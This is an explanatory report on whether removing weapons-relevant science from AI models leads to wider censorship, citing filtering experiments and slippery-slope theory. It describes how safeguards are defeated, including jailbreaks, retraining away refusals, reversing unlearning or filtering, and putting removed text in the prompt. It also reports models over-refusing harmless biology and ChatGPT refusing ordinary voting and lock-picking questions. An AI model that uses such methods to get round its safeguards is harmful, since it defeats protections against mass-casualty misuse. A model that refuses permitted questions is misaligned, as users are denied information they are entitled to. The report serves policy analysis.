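# Does filtering dangerous science out of AI models lead to wider censorship?

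## How dangerous science is removed from AI models, and the slippery-slope objection

A large language model produces text using statistical patterns learned from a huge body of writing, mostly from the internet. That writing includes virology papers, chemistry manuals and histories of weapons programmes, so a model can pick up information that would help someone build a mass-casualty weapon. AI developers have begun to keep such information out of their models, or out of the answers their models give. In this report, hazard filtering means either practice.

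Critics worry that a company that has built the means to delete one subject from a model may find it easier to delete others, and that a public used to the first deletion may object less to the next. "Wider removal" here means deleting political, religious, copyrighted or commercially inconvenient content. Whether hazard filtering makes wider removal more likely depends more on companies and governments than on software. This section starts with the software because removal methods differ a good deal in how they change a model and how easily someone can reverse them.

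### Where developers remove content

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns language and facts by predicting the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents called the pretraining data. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, including which requests it refuses. A developer can remove content before pretraining begins, during post-training, or after the model is finished.

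Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the pretraining data. They delete documents on the chosen subject using a blocklist of words or a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories such as hazardous and harmless). The model then mostly lacks the removed knowledge, and restoring it requires further training on the missing text. A developer who later wants a broader filter has to repeat at least part of an expensive training run.

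Post-training changes a model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. Users can get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass them, and anyone with the model's parameters can train the refusals away. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how loosely a model's refusals are connected to its knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of OpenAI's latest flagship model on a task that involves getting DNA orders past the screening software meant to catch dangerous sequences. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8 per cent. An early version with post-training but no output filter refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models in the same setup had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version within two weeks that refused every request.

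Unlearning is more ambitious. It alters a finished model so that the model no longer shows particular knowledge. One well-known method retrains the model so that its internal activity on the unwanted subject drifts towards a random pattern, while its activity on other subjects stays as it was. This sounds like deletion, but most of the evidence points to suppression. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, surveyed earlier attempts to make such changes stick and found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo them. (A step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters.)

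An output filter is separate from the model. It checks users' requests or the model's answers while the model is in use, and blocks those it classes as hazardous. It works only while someone keeps it running. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), a news article on the company's own disclosures. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The flag also switched off logging, so Anthropic had to go back through the raw transcripts to find out what had been asked. Users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, can often discard the filter.

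These differences partly support and partly weaken the case against hazard filtering. An output filter can take on a new subject as soon as somebody has a classifier for it, and can drop one just as fast. A pretraining filter is slower to widen, but its effects are harder for outsiders to notice than a blocked answer, because a missing fact looks like ordinary ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues remarked that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what or how much they removed.

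### What the filtering experiments found

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of filtering weapons-relevant biology out of pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text with about 8 per cent of the documents removed. They then tested the models on dual-use biology, which can be used for good or harm. The questions are fairly harmless proxies for truly dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right on the original four-option test, so the researchers threw out questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version that never shows the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering made little difference to their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

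Anthropic's own experiment produced a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33 per cent relative reduction in harmful capability. That figure refers to the margin over guessing, which yields 25 per cent. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 per cent of the test questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8 per cent, so the margin fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. Because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, the result is weak evidence of how much filtering would reduce a strong model's harmful capability.

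Removing whole documents is crude, since a dangerous sentence can appear in an otherwise ordinary article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in other sciences and the humanities held steady.

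Filtering can be selective outside ordinary language too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors at the UK AI Security Institute, examined models that learn from protein sequences the way a chatbot learns from sentences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. When the researchers removed only some virus families, predictions worsened mainly for those families.

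Studies differ on how much better filtering resists retraining than other methods do. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on some 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the competing post-training methods could withstand. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid those methods but not the filtering. Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filters. Their document-filtered model needed only about one and a half times as much retraining text to recover as a model that had gone through unlearning, although the best token filter needed thirteen times as much.

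Maiwald and colleagues spent under $80 of computing time to restore the performance their largest protein model had lost to filtering, and estimated that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the protein work, describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". Scale, an AI company that worked with Princeton University and others on filtered biology models, likewise reported that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it.

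The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to retrain on. O'Brien and colleagues thought getting that text was the real obstacle, since their own dataset and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public. So a filter on an open-weight model lasts about as long as the missing material stays hard to find. Newspaper reports of a massacre or the text of a banned religious book are usually easy to find somewhere in the world. If they were filtered out too, a technically able person could presumably restore them to an open-weight model more cheaply than weapons knowledge, though most users would never try.

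Someone can also get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting hazardous text in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with the scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models did well. Adding a technique from the unlearning family stopped this, but combining retraining with text in the prompt defeated every defence they tried. A model that can search the web may find the missing text itself.

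Finally, filtering seems to work better on some content than on others. When other researchers filtered toxic language from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works well on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but poorly on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. If they are right, a censor could use filtering to remove a particular event or person from a model's knowledge, but it would be less useful for giving the model a political outlook.

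### The objection as a causal claim

People often put the objection as "hazard filtering leads to censorship", and a good deal hides in "leads to". Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a long legal article on when such arguments deserve belief, gives a usable definition. A slippery slope exists whenever decision A, which a person might well favour, ends up "materially increasing the probability" that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Here A is hazard filtering and B is wider removal. The quantity in dispute is a difference between two probabilities:

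P(wider removal given hazard filtering) − P(wider removal without hazard filtering)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's AI models have a 70 per cent chance of losing political content within ten years if developers filter out dangerous science, and a 65 per cent chance if they do not. A critic who predicts censorship would probably be right, but the filtering would add only five percentage points to the risk. Abandoning filtering would leave a 65 per cent risk of censorship and lose whatever protection the filters provide.

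A model with both a bioweapons filter and a political one therefore does not establish the objection, and neither does a count of countries on its own. A government that wants tight control may demand both kinds of filter, and the two will then appear together even if neither influences the other. So "given hazard filtering" in the formula has to mean what would happen if developers adopted it and everything else about the country stayed the same. Nobody can run that experiment, but people can look for cases that come close: places where political removal arrived before hazard filtering or without it, companies that filtered hazards for years without extending the filters to other topics, and documents that trace a political filter back to a tool, budget or legal power first created to deal with weapons.

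Rizzo and Whitman (2003) argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that, for slippery-slope arguments in general, a first step only has to make the next one more likely, not highly likely or inevitable. A small increase in the chance of something very bad can be reason enough to hesitate. Volokh therefore separates how likely the first step is to bring about the later outcome from how much one values the first step and dislikes the outcome. Two people could agree on how much filtering raises the chance of wider censorship and still disagree about whether to filter.

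Volokh also insists on naming the mechanism by which one step would lead to another. His running example is gun registration, which might lead to confiscation because the government would know which houses to search, or because people would come to see gun ownership as a privilege that the state grants. The first is a cost-lowering slope, in which one step makes another easier to take, and the second is an attitude-altering slope, in which one step makes people more willing to accept another. Critics of hazard filtering rely on both arguments, which call for evidence about engineering costs in the first case and about opinions or precedents in the second.

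### Lines that cannot be drawn and lines that do not hold

Arguments about filtering often mix two largely unrelated objections. One is the logical objection that no principled line separates hazardous science from other content, so anyone who accepts removing one cannot consistently oppose removing the rest. The other is the empirical prediction that, even if such a line exists, the people in charge will not keep to it.

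One way to test the logical complaint is to ask whether specialists can write a definition, apply it to difficult cases and agree with one another. Biologists have started to do this. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 prompts that experts with doctorates wrote and sorted into three tiers: a narrow band of catastrophic topics to restrict, a band of risky research to open to verified scientists, and ordinary biology for everyone. Getting a model to follow these tiers is a separate problem. In early November 2026 one Anthropic model's rate of answering the harmless prompts rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, which still left about 43 per cent of them unanswered, although the experts thought anyone should be able to ask them. Such failures are false positives, harmless content that a filter wrongly blocks. O'Brien and colleagues set aside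 the problem of definition and used an existing test as their target.

So the border is blurred, but mainly between one kind of biology and another. Doubt about whether a paper on viral transmission is hazardous gives nobody a reason to classify an opposition party's manifesto as hazardous. The logical objection is stronger where hazardous science and politics overlap. An investigation into a government's chemical attack on its own citizens is political speech, but it may also contain details about the weapon. A definition of hazardous material that cannot separate those details from the accusation would give a censor a principled excuse to suppress the accusation. Evidence for a logical slope would be many such cases that experts could not agree on how to handle.

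These arguments do not answer the empirical objection. Volokh argues that slippery slopes can occur even where a principled distinction is available, because the risk depends on whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line in the same place. Even a perfect definition of hazardous biology offers no protection against wider censorship if a later minister can add a category to the list, or if a company's lawyers can send their own requests to the team that runs the filter. The relevant evidence is historical and institutional: whether official lists of dangerous material have grown beyond their original purpose, whether filters built for one kind of content were later used to block others, who had the authority to widen them, and whether anyone successfully opposed their expansion.

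## The case that hazard filtering leads to wider removal

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that techniques for stopping a model from producing harmful text work just as well on text that someone powerful wants to suppress. Ball is a doctoral researcher in AI, and Hackemann is a political scientist. Their paper won an award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, according to a notice from their university, LMU Munich (*The other side of AI safety*, 2026).

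### Tools that serve any purpose

Ball and Hackemann write about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Hazard filtering is one small part of that effort. Their argument starts from the definition of alignment, which leaves open whose intentions and values count. A developer can use the same training to make a model refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or questions about a massacre, so whoever defines the values decides what the model suppresses. A more accurate classifier that helps a safety team block fewer innocent questions would also help a censor pick out dissent with fewer mistakes.

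Ball and Hackemann worry about governments and about the companies that train the largest models. Governments seldom build these models, but they can pass laws that bind the companies, and officials could interpret a law against "harmful content" broadly, perhaps on grounds of national security. Companies control the training directly, and outsiders see little of it. Ball and Hackemann think both have already shaped models politically, and they cite Elon Musk's changes to his company's chatbot, Grok, and Chinese chatbots that refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

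They also compare the stages at which a developer can intervene. In the table below, "Control in use" covers output filters and system prompts, which are instructions the developer places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user.

| | Pretraining filtering | Post-training | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining pipeline | The model's parameters | The running system |
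| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The more deeply information is removed from a model, the more resources it takes. Removing a fact from the model's knowledge requires control of the whole training operation, so only the developer, or a state that can give the developer orders, can do it. Ball and Hackemann add that within pretraining, a list of keywords or websites is enough to remove a particular event, whereas removing a viewpoint takes a trained classifier and more skill, though better language models are making that easier.

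Every safeguard suppresses something, so the authors need a way to tell misuse from legitimate use. Even on the strictest reading, they count control as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information. They also count control that puts the private interests of a few powerful actors above those of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They leave cases such as hate speech unsettled because societies disagree about them. Under this definition, a developer that quietly removed reports about its own lawsuits would be misusing its filter, even with no government involved. A bioweapons filter would not be misuse simply because it withholds information, but it might be if it also removed reporting on a government's chemical attacks.

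Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, citing suicides that followed conversations with badly aligned chatbots and the help an unguarded model could give criminals and terrorists. But they also want more checks on the people who run the safeguards: independent audits, standard tests that can detect suppression without the company's cooperation, competition among many models, and users who know what to look for.

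### Censorship under another name

*AI Alignment Is Censorship* is a blunter paper by Wang, who studies digital surveillance and online censorship, and Göksel, an engineer who works on language models. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states or corporations. By that definition, a bioweapons filter is censorship as soon as a company installs it. They don't think all censorship is wrong, but they object to words such as "alignment", "safety" and "guardrails" because these make a political decision about acceptable speech sound like engineering. They note that social media companies use the same kinds of control, and that nobody would let those companies call it alignment with universal human values. They think debates about AI risk focus on models or users becoming too powerful and neglect the power of the companies and of the states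 behind them.

This definition makes hazard filtering a form of censorship, so the claim that hazard filtering leads to censorship can't be tested as a prediction. The part of the essay that bears on the causal question is its account of how content controls escape notice and spread.

Like O'Brien and colleagues, Wang and Göksel found that developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are vague about what they filter out of pretraining data. Meta refers to "a variety of Meta safety standards". Fuller disclosure would be of limited help, because outsiders could confirm it only by retraining the model, which very few could afford. Secrecy makes it politically easier to widen a filter, even when the technical work stays the same, because people cannot object to a new category of removal if they never learn that it exists.

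Wang and Göksel argue that gaps can spread through synthetic data, which is text written by one model and used to train another. A model that never learned about a subject will not write about it, so a later model trained on its output may have the same gap, even at a company that never chose to filter the subject. They expect controls to accumulate in this way and become harder to reverse. The mechanism is plausible, but a model without virology would pass on a gap in virology, not in other subjects. Inheritance would make political removal more damaging if it happened, but does little to make it more likely. Developers who also train on new human writing would fill part of the gap.

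Wang and Göksel also see a legal incentive to remove too much. Section 230, a US statute, largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. AI companies argue, for copyright reasons, that their models create text instead of hosting it. That position could leave them liable for the output, so the cautious response is to refuse more questions. Wang and Göksel observed that ChatGPT would refuse questions about lock-picking, although diagrams circulate freely on Instagram, and that before the 2024 US election OpenAI instructed it to refuse general questions about voting procedures. These examples show how readily a company can add topics unrelated to mass-casualty weapons, but they are poor evidence that hazard filtering was the cause, since fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could explain both.

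### Cameras on street lamps

Neither piece explains in any detail why one filter should make another more likely. Volokh's article explains this best, although its examples come mostly from guns, speech and privacy. His clearest example of a cost-lowering slope is a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. At first surveillance would be limited, with the police reusing the tapes every day and having no face-recognition software. Full surveillance would add face recognition and a permanent archive.

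Volokh invents an electorate. Twenty per cent of voters oppose all cameras, 20 per cent want limited surveillance and nothing more, and 60 per cent would like full surveillance but would accept the limited kind. Cameras are expensive, so 30 per cent of the people who like either scheme vote against it on grounds of cost. The results follow:

- limited surveillance, proposed first: 70% of (20 + 60) = 56%, so it passes
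- full surveillance, proposed first: 70% of 60 = 42%, so it fails
- full surveillance, proposed once the cameras are up: 60%, so it passes

Nobody in this example changed their mind about privacy. The voters who wanted only limited surveillance helped to pass it, which removed the expense that had prevented full surveillance. If they had voted no, there would have been no cameras, which some of them would have preferred to the final result. Volokh mentions a similar real case. The US government introduced Social Security numbers with an assurance that they would not become national identity numbers, but once it had paid for the system, officials were tempted to use the numbers for much else.

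Several groups inside and around an AI developer have a say in what it filters. Suppose the safety team wants to remove only weapons-relevant biology. The legal department wants certain copyrighted books removed and the sales team wants to please a foreign ministry, but neither can justify building a filter for its purpose. Then the safety team builds one. Volokh advises anyone facing such a decision to ask what information, tools, experience and legal power it would create. Here, the developer gains an inventory of its pretraining data sorted by subject, and software for training classifiers and deleting documents. Its engineers also learn how much they can delete before the model gets worse at other things, which addresses the concern of colleagues who liked the idea of wider removal but expected it to be done badly.

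Legal power may matter more than any of these. A statute that let a regulator inspect pretraining data for weapons content, or order its removal, would give a later government an office, a staff and a procedure. That government could then add a category by amending the statute, rather than having to pass a new law and fight over whether the state should have such powers at all. Critics could add that a company that has cleanly removed virology will struggle to convince a court that it cannot remove a novel.

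Volokh's arithmetic, though, assumes that a majority already wants the broader policy and that cost is what stops them. If only 40 per cent of his voters had favoured full surveillance, it would have failed with or without cameras on the lamp posts. Ball and Hackemann's own comparison weakens the cost assumption. Changing a system prompt costs almost nothing, so a company that wants its chatbot to avoid a political subject saves almost nothing by having built a bioweapons filter first. The cost-lowering slope is more plausible in pretraining, where filtering is hard and expensive.

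Experience with a first measure can also discourage further ones. Volokh notes that if a modest first programme fails, voters may grow more sceptical of an ambitious one. A model that refuses many harmless biology questions, as one of Anthropic's did in SecureBio's tests, gives people a reason not to filter anything else.

### How a first filter could change opinions

Volokh suggests that an attitude-altering slope can occur without anyone being stupid. Most people have no time to study the dangers of something like peyote, so they treat the fact that it is illegal as some evidence that it is harmful. He cites a survey by Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 per cent when interviewers said Congress had enacted them.

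He saw something similar in the debate over internet surveillance after the attacks of September 2001. In 1979 the US Supreme Court had allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person dialled. Twenty-two years later, most people on both sides assumed that ruling was correct and argued about whether tracking someone's web browsing was comparable. Few asked whether the police should have had that power at all. In the AI equivalent, people would argue about whether extremist propaganda is more like virology or ordinary politics, and would no longer ask whether a company should be removing subjects from a model's training data.

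Volokh offers conjectures, which he calls unproven, that this effect is strongest when people have no firm views already, when they trust the institution that took the first step, and when the question looks technical. What to include in pretraining data is a technical question, and probably few people have thought much about it. It is less clear that people would trust the company doing the filtering. Volokh expects laws that look like favours to special interests to influence opinion less, and many people may see a technology company's filter that way. Many people also hold firm views about political and religious censorship, so the effect would probably be weakest for the removals that critics fear most and stronger for obscure ones, such as technical material on a borderline subject.

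Small steps avoid some of that resistance. Volokh imagines a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which hardly anyone owns. Most voters wouldn't care much, or would defer to whichever experts seemed confident. People who fought the ban would look like fanatics, and by the sixth or seventh such measure journalists would have lost interest. He thinks judges behave similarly, giving less scrutiny to a case close to several precedents than to one far from all of them.

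A developer's list of prohibited subjects could begin with pathogens, then grow to include toxins, explosives, the manufacture of illegal drugs, hacking tools and manuals for terrorists. Each addition resembles the one before, so an engineer who delayed a product launch to contest it would seem petty, whereas a proposal to go straight from pathogens to a banned religious text would cause an argument.

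However, Mayo argues in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* that a true slippery slope runs through intermediate cases, and that a single leap to disaster doesn't count as one. Without such cases, a list of dangerous techniques could grow very long and still contain no political material. Terrorism is the most likely place for a technical list to become a political one, because one document can contain both instructions and a manifesto, and because governments disagree about who is a terrorist.

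Gaps in a filter also create pressure to widen it. Volokh observes that when people widely flout a ban, its supporters tend to ask for stronger enforcement, and a new restriction can then be seen as closing a loophole. Hazard filters have serious gaps. For instance, a model can still use the missing science if a user puts it in the prompt. A developer worried about this might then restrict what the model can find on the web, or delete papers on neighbouring subjects from the training data. Most of these further restrictions would still apply only to science.

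A defence against jailbreaks that extract weapons knowledge may also stop a dissident from getting round a political refusal. Wang and Göksel, who want more research into circumventing AI censorship, ask whether jailbreaking might be an act of resistance. This overlap between safety and censorship is one of the better arguments for a causal link. Safety research can make a government's censorship more effective without making the government more eager to censor, and a government may be more willing to demand a filter that is hard to get round.

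### Where dangerous science meets ordinary science

Legal scholars have long asked what happens when the people who apply a rule cannot tell where it ends, and Frederick Schauer's article "Slippery Slopes" (1985) supplied much of their vocabulary. As Mayo recounts it, Schauer called the decision under discussion the "instant case" and the feared later one the "danger case", and he separated slippery slopes from several arguments that resemble them. One of these, the argument from excess breadth, fits hazard filtering well. It objects that a principle is already too broad when it is adopted, even if nobody extends it later. Suppose a state bans the publication of plans for a hydrogen bomb on the grounds that publication could endanger the public. That reason also covers articles arguing against seat belts or motorcycle helmets.

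A narrower reason avoids the problem. "This could help someone kill thousands of people" applies to the bomb plans but not to the motorcyclists. Volokh describes a parallel in free-speech law on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. If courts allowed a ban on racial epithets because such speech has "low value", other courts could use the same words to uphold bans on profanity or flag burning. A developer makes this mistake when it justifies its bioweapons filter by citing "harmful content", and avoids it by specifying mass-casualty weapons.

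Schauer thought a genuine slippery slope required either imprecise language or later decision-makers who fail to grasp a rule's distinction, since the people who apply a rule usually didn't write it. Volokh disagrees. In his example of street cameras, the slope can occur even though every voter understands the difference between limited and full surveillance. But vague language still gives the people who apply a rule more discretion. Mayo adds that breadth and slope are easy to separate in court, where judges must give reasons, and much harder to separate elsewhere. His example is a grandparent who gives one grandchild an extravagant present, which may or may not set a precedent for the others. AI developers are often in a similar position, because they can delete a set of documents without publishing a reason. Outsiders then can't tell what else that reason would cover.

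Schauer also described arguments about added authority. When an appeal court rules that six jurors are enough for a criminal trial, it also rules that courts may decide the size of juries. Schauer distinguished such arguments from slippery slopes. Mayo counts them as a kind of slope, because people mostly object to new authority for fear of how its holder will use it later. Critics of hazard filtering can similarly argue that anyone who accepts that a company may remove virology also accepts that the company may decide what knowledge a model contains. That power could outlast the consensus about virology.

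The scientific boundary is hard to draw partly because of how language models store knowledge. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model, unlike a database, has no separate entry for each fact that an engineer could find and erase. A developer can leave a particular paper on designing viruses out of the training text. Removing knowledge of "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is harder, because the model learns it from patterns spread across many documents, and there is no obvious way to turn such an open-ended aim into a task for an algorithm. Models also generalise, so one that has never seen a recipe may be able to work it out from the chemistry it does know.

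The boundary problem is strongest when a model can work out what a filter removed. A developer who wanted to keep a capable model from working out a dangerous synthesis would have to remove the general chemistry that the synthesis relies on, some of which schools teach to teenagers. As models get better at reasoning, they can reconstruct more from what remains, so a filter that was wide enough for one generation of models might be too narrow for the next.

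The filtering experiments so far, including Rathi and Radford's with medicine and biology, do not show ordinary science disappearing on that scale. But they used language models that were small by current standards, and models of that size are not good at working out what their training text left out. It is still unknown how well a narrow filter would stop a far stronger model from doing so.

A developer may also prefer a broad filter because a precise one is harder to run. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh points out that a nuanced rule takes effort to apply and is easy to get wrong, which can make a compromise unstable. Deleting all of virology is simpler than asking experts about each paper. The same burden can also lead people to abandon a restriction. Volokh notes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of giving up its obscenity exception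 to free speech, partly because the test was so hard to apply.

Losing school chemistry would be a serious drawback, and developers should count it against hazard filtering. But a loss of science doesn't show that political material would be removed too. Critics need a further argument for that, perhaps that users accustomed to large gaps in a model's knowledge would be slower to notice one more, which nobody appears to have tested.

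### From "can be reused" to "will be reused"

Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, discuss an obvious reply to slippery slope arguments, which they call the automaton objection. It holds that if the first decision is good and the later one is bad, we can make the first and refuse the later one when it comes up. Volokh answers that different people will be deciding. His example is Princeton's health commission. In 1993 its vice-chairwoman denied any slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, saying that the commission's overriding concern was children's access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The machines may have had nothing to do with the later ban, but the assurance did not bind the people who enacted it. Similarly, a safety team's promise to filter only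 weapons science would not bind a future chief executive or minister unless somebody had put it into law or a contract.

A promise of restraint is therefore weak protection, but that does not show that anyone will widen the filter, and the critics' evidence for this is weaker than their language suggests. Ball and Hackemann establish that the methods can remove political content and that governments and companies have used some of them to do it. They describe the keyword lists of Chinese AI companies as similar to the ordinary methods developers use to clean pretraining data, but similarity does not show that one came from the other. The changes to Grok apparently came from its system prompt, which can be changed without a hazard filter. To show that hazard filtering in particular is "building a censor's toolkit", critics would have to find a censor who used a tool made by hazard researchers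 and would have had trouble replacing it. Neither Ball and Hackemann nor Wang and Göksel describe such a case.

Developers would have many of the tools for wider removal even without hazard filtering, because they use routine data filtering and post-training for other purposes. Ball and Hackemann list the filtering that developers do before pretraining: they remove duplicates, personal information and adult websites, sometimes by counting "dirty words". Wang and Göksel credit post-training and a simple chat interface with making ChatGPT popular. Hazard filtering could still add three things a censor would want: classifiers that recognise a subject without relying on keywords, defences that survive retraining, and proof that a developer can remove a whole field without ruining the model.

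The evidence for the effects on opinion comes from outside AI. Neither critique cites a survey or experiment showing that people who accept a bioweapons filter become more willing to accept a political one. Volokh chose not to base his article on case studies because it is so hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. He notes that confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

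Hazard filtering could also make wider removal less likely. Volokh acknowledges that gun registration might energise gun owners and so make broader controls less likely. Rizzo and Whitman note that a persuasive slippery-slope argument can prevent the outcome it predicts. An award-winning paper that warns AI researchers about censorship is presumably meant to help prevent it.

The argument that hazard filtering will lead to wider removal, not just that it can, is most convincing for actors with a moderate interest in wider removal. A government set on controlling what chatbots say about it will pay for its own filters whether or not anyone has built one for bioweapons, and a company with no wish to delete political content will not start because deletion has become cheaper. A working hazard filter could change the decisions of actors in between, such as a legal department with a long list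 of grievances or a ministry that wants certain subjects removed but has no budget for it. They are like Volokh's voters who liked full surveillance but balked at the price.

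## The case that hazard filtering can be kept narrow

Defenders of hazard filtering can accept that a censor could reuse the tools and still doubt that filtering makes wider censorship likely. They can argue that the reason for removing weapons science doesn't apply to politics or religion, and that governments determined to censor have other ways to do it. Some filtering researchers even think filtering could reduce AI companies' control, by making powerful models safe enough to give away.

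### A reason that stops at weapons

A working protocol for making a virus spread more easily could help one person kill thousands without having to persuade anyone. Any harm a pamphlet or sermon does comes from changing people's minds, and other people can answer it. Hardly anyone needs the protocol to vote, worship or follow the news, whereas political speech is worth protecting largely because anybody may read it. A government could sensibly license a few laboratories to read about enhancing viruses, but requiring a licence to read an account of a massacre would defeat the purpose of publishing it.

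Biosecurity specialists have proposed rules based on this reasoning. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels by how much it would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, such as designing a more transmissible virus. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The next covers genetic sequences and protein structures from viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The highest covers experimental results on viruses from families that could cause a human pandemic, when those viruses have been altered in ways that make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains. The rules would apply only to newly produced data, and they would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak,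 when scientists need to share results quickly.

Evidence can count against a category of this kind, whereas a minister who says that a banned book threatens national unity rarely offers a test that the claim could fail. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from genomes, left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then retrained it on human-infecting viruses and it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. If the retraining had made no difference, there would have been less reason to restrict the data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models learned the same things from less sensitive material.

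Their proposal is aimed at data that specialised biology models could learn from, so it gives only limited support to filtering chatbots. Jassi Pannu, one of its authors, says the concern isn't off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Someone could endorse all five levels and still object to deleting virology papers from a chatbot's pretraining data.

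Researchers who filter text for language models have had less reason to be precise. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance* held about 6,000 terms, some as ordinary as "pathogen", and their stricter filter removed documents that contained two or more of them. Having a classifier review the flagged documents in the last phase of training cut the share removed in that phase from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. The researchers had chosen to err on the side of removing too much, and because the models' general test scores barely suffered, they came to think that filtering too little was the more common problem. A developer who agrees has no engineering reason to keep a filter narrow, although most of what such a blocklist wrongly removes is presumably biology and medicine.

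The claim that most readers lose little is weakest where the science has become a political issue. One of the six topics in the test O'Brien and colleagues used is pathogens that researchers have deliberately made more dangerous. People disagree publicly about whether anyone should do such work, and a citizen following the debate might reasonably ask a chatbot what the experiments involved. A filter that removed protocols and measurements but kept histories, news reports and arguments would preserve most of the material about that debate. Filtering by a list of 6,000 terms would not separate the technical details from the rest in this way.

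The difference in justification is a good answer to the logical objection that anyone who accepts one removal must accept the rest. It is a weaker answer to the empirical objection that one removal will lead to others in practice. As Volokh warned, a sound distinction protects people only if those who later hold the power apply it in the same way.

### What a determined government could do anyway

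Ball and Hackemann report two objections to their own warning. The first is that governments keen on censoring AI have other methods, such as banning the models they dislike, as China has done with Western ones. If a government would have achieved the same censorship without hazard filters, the filters barely change the probability of censorship, and the slippery-slope argument fails for that country.

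Ball and Hackemann do not answer this objection directly, but a ban is a poor substitute for a filter. It is conspicuous and deprives people of a useful product. A government that bans foreign chatbots will usually want domestic ones to replace them, and someone then has to keep those from producing unwelcome content. Unlike a ban, a filter can also affect people in other countries. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a company hoping to sell in a large, strict market might apply that market's rules to all its users, because maintaining a separate version for each region is expensive.

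The existence of other means is a strong reason to think that a determined government will censor AI with or without hazard filters, but a weaker reason to think that the filters don't affect how well the censorship works or how many people it reaches. It is also little guide to what actors with only a moderate interest in removal would do, since they might not pay for any other means.

### How far courts help

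The second objection is that constitutions and independent courts in liberal democracies stop governments, and usually companies too, from using AI in ways that damage basic rights. Supporters can cite the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act. Ball and Hackemann say both laws ban practices that could manipulate public opinion or discriminate against certain groups, and impose reporting duties on companies.

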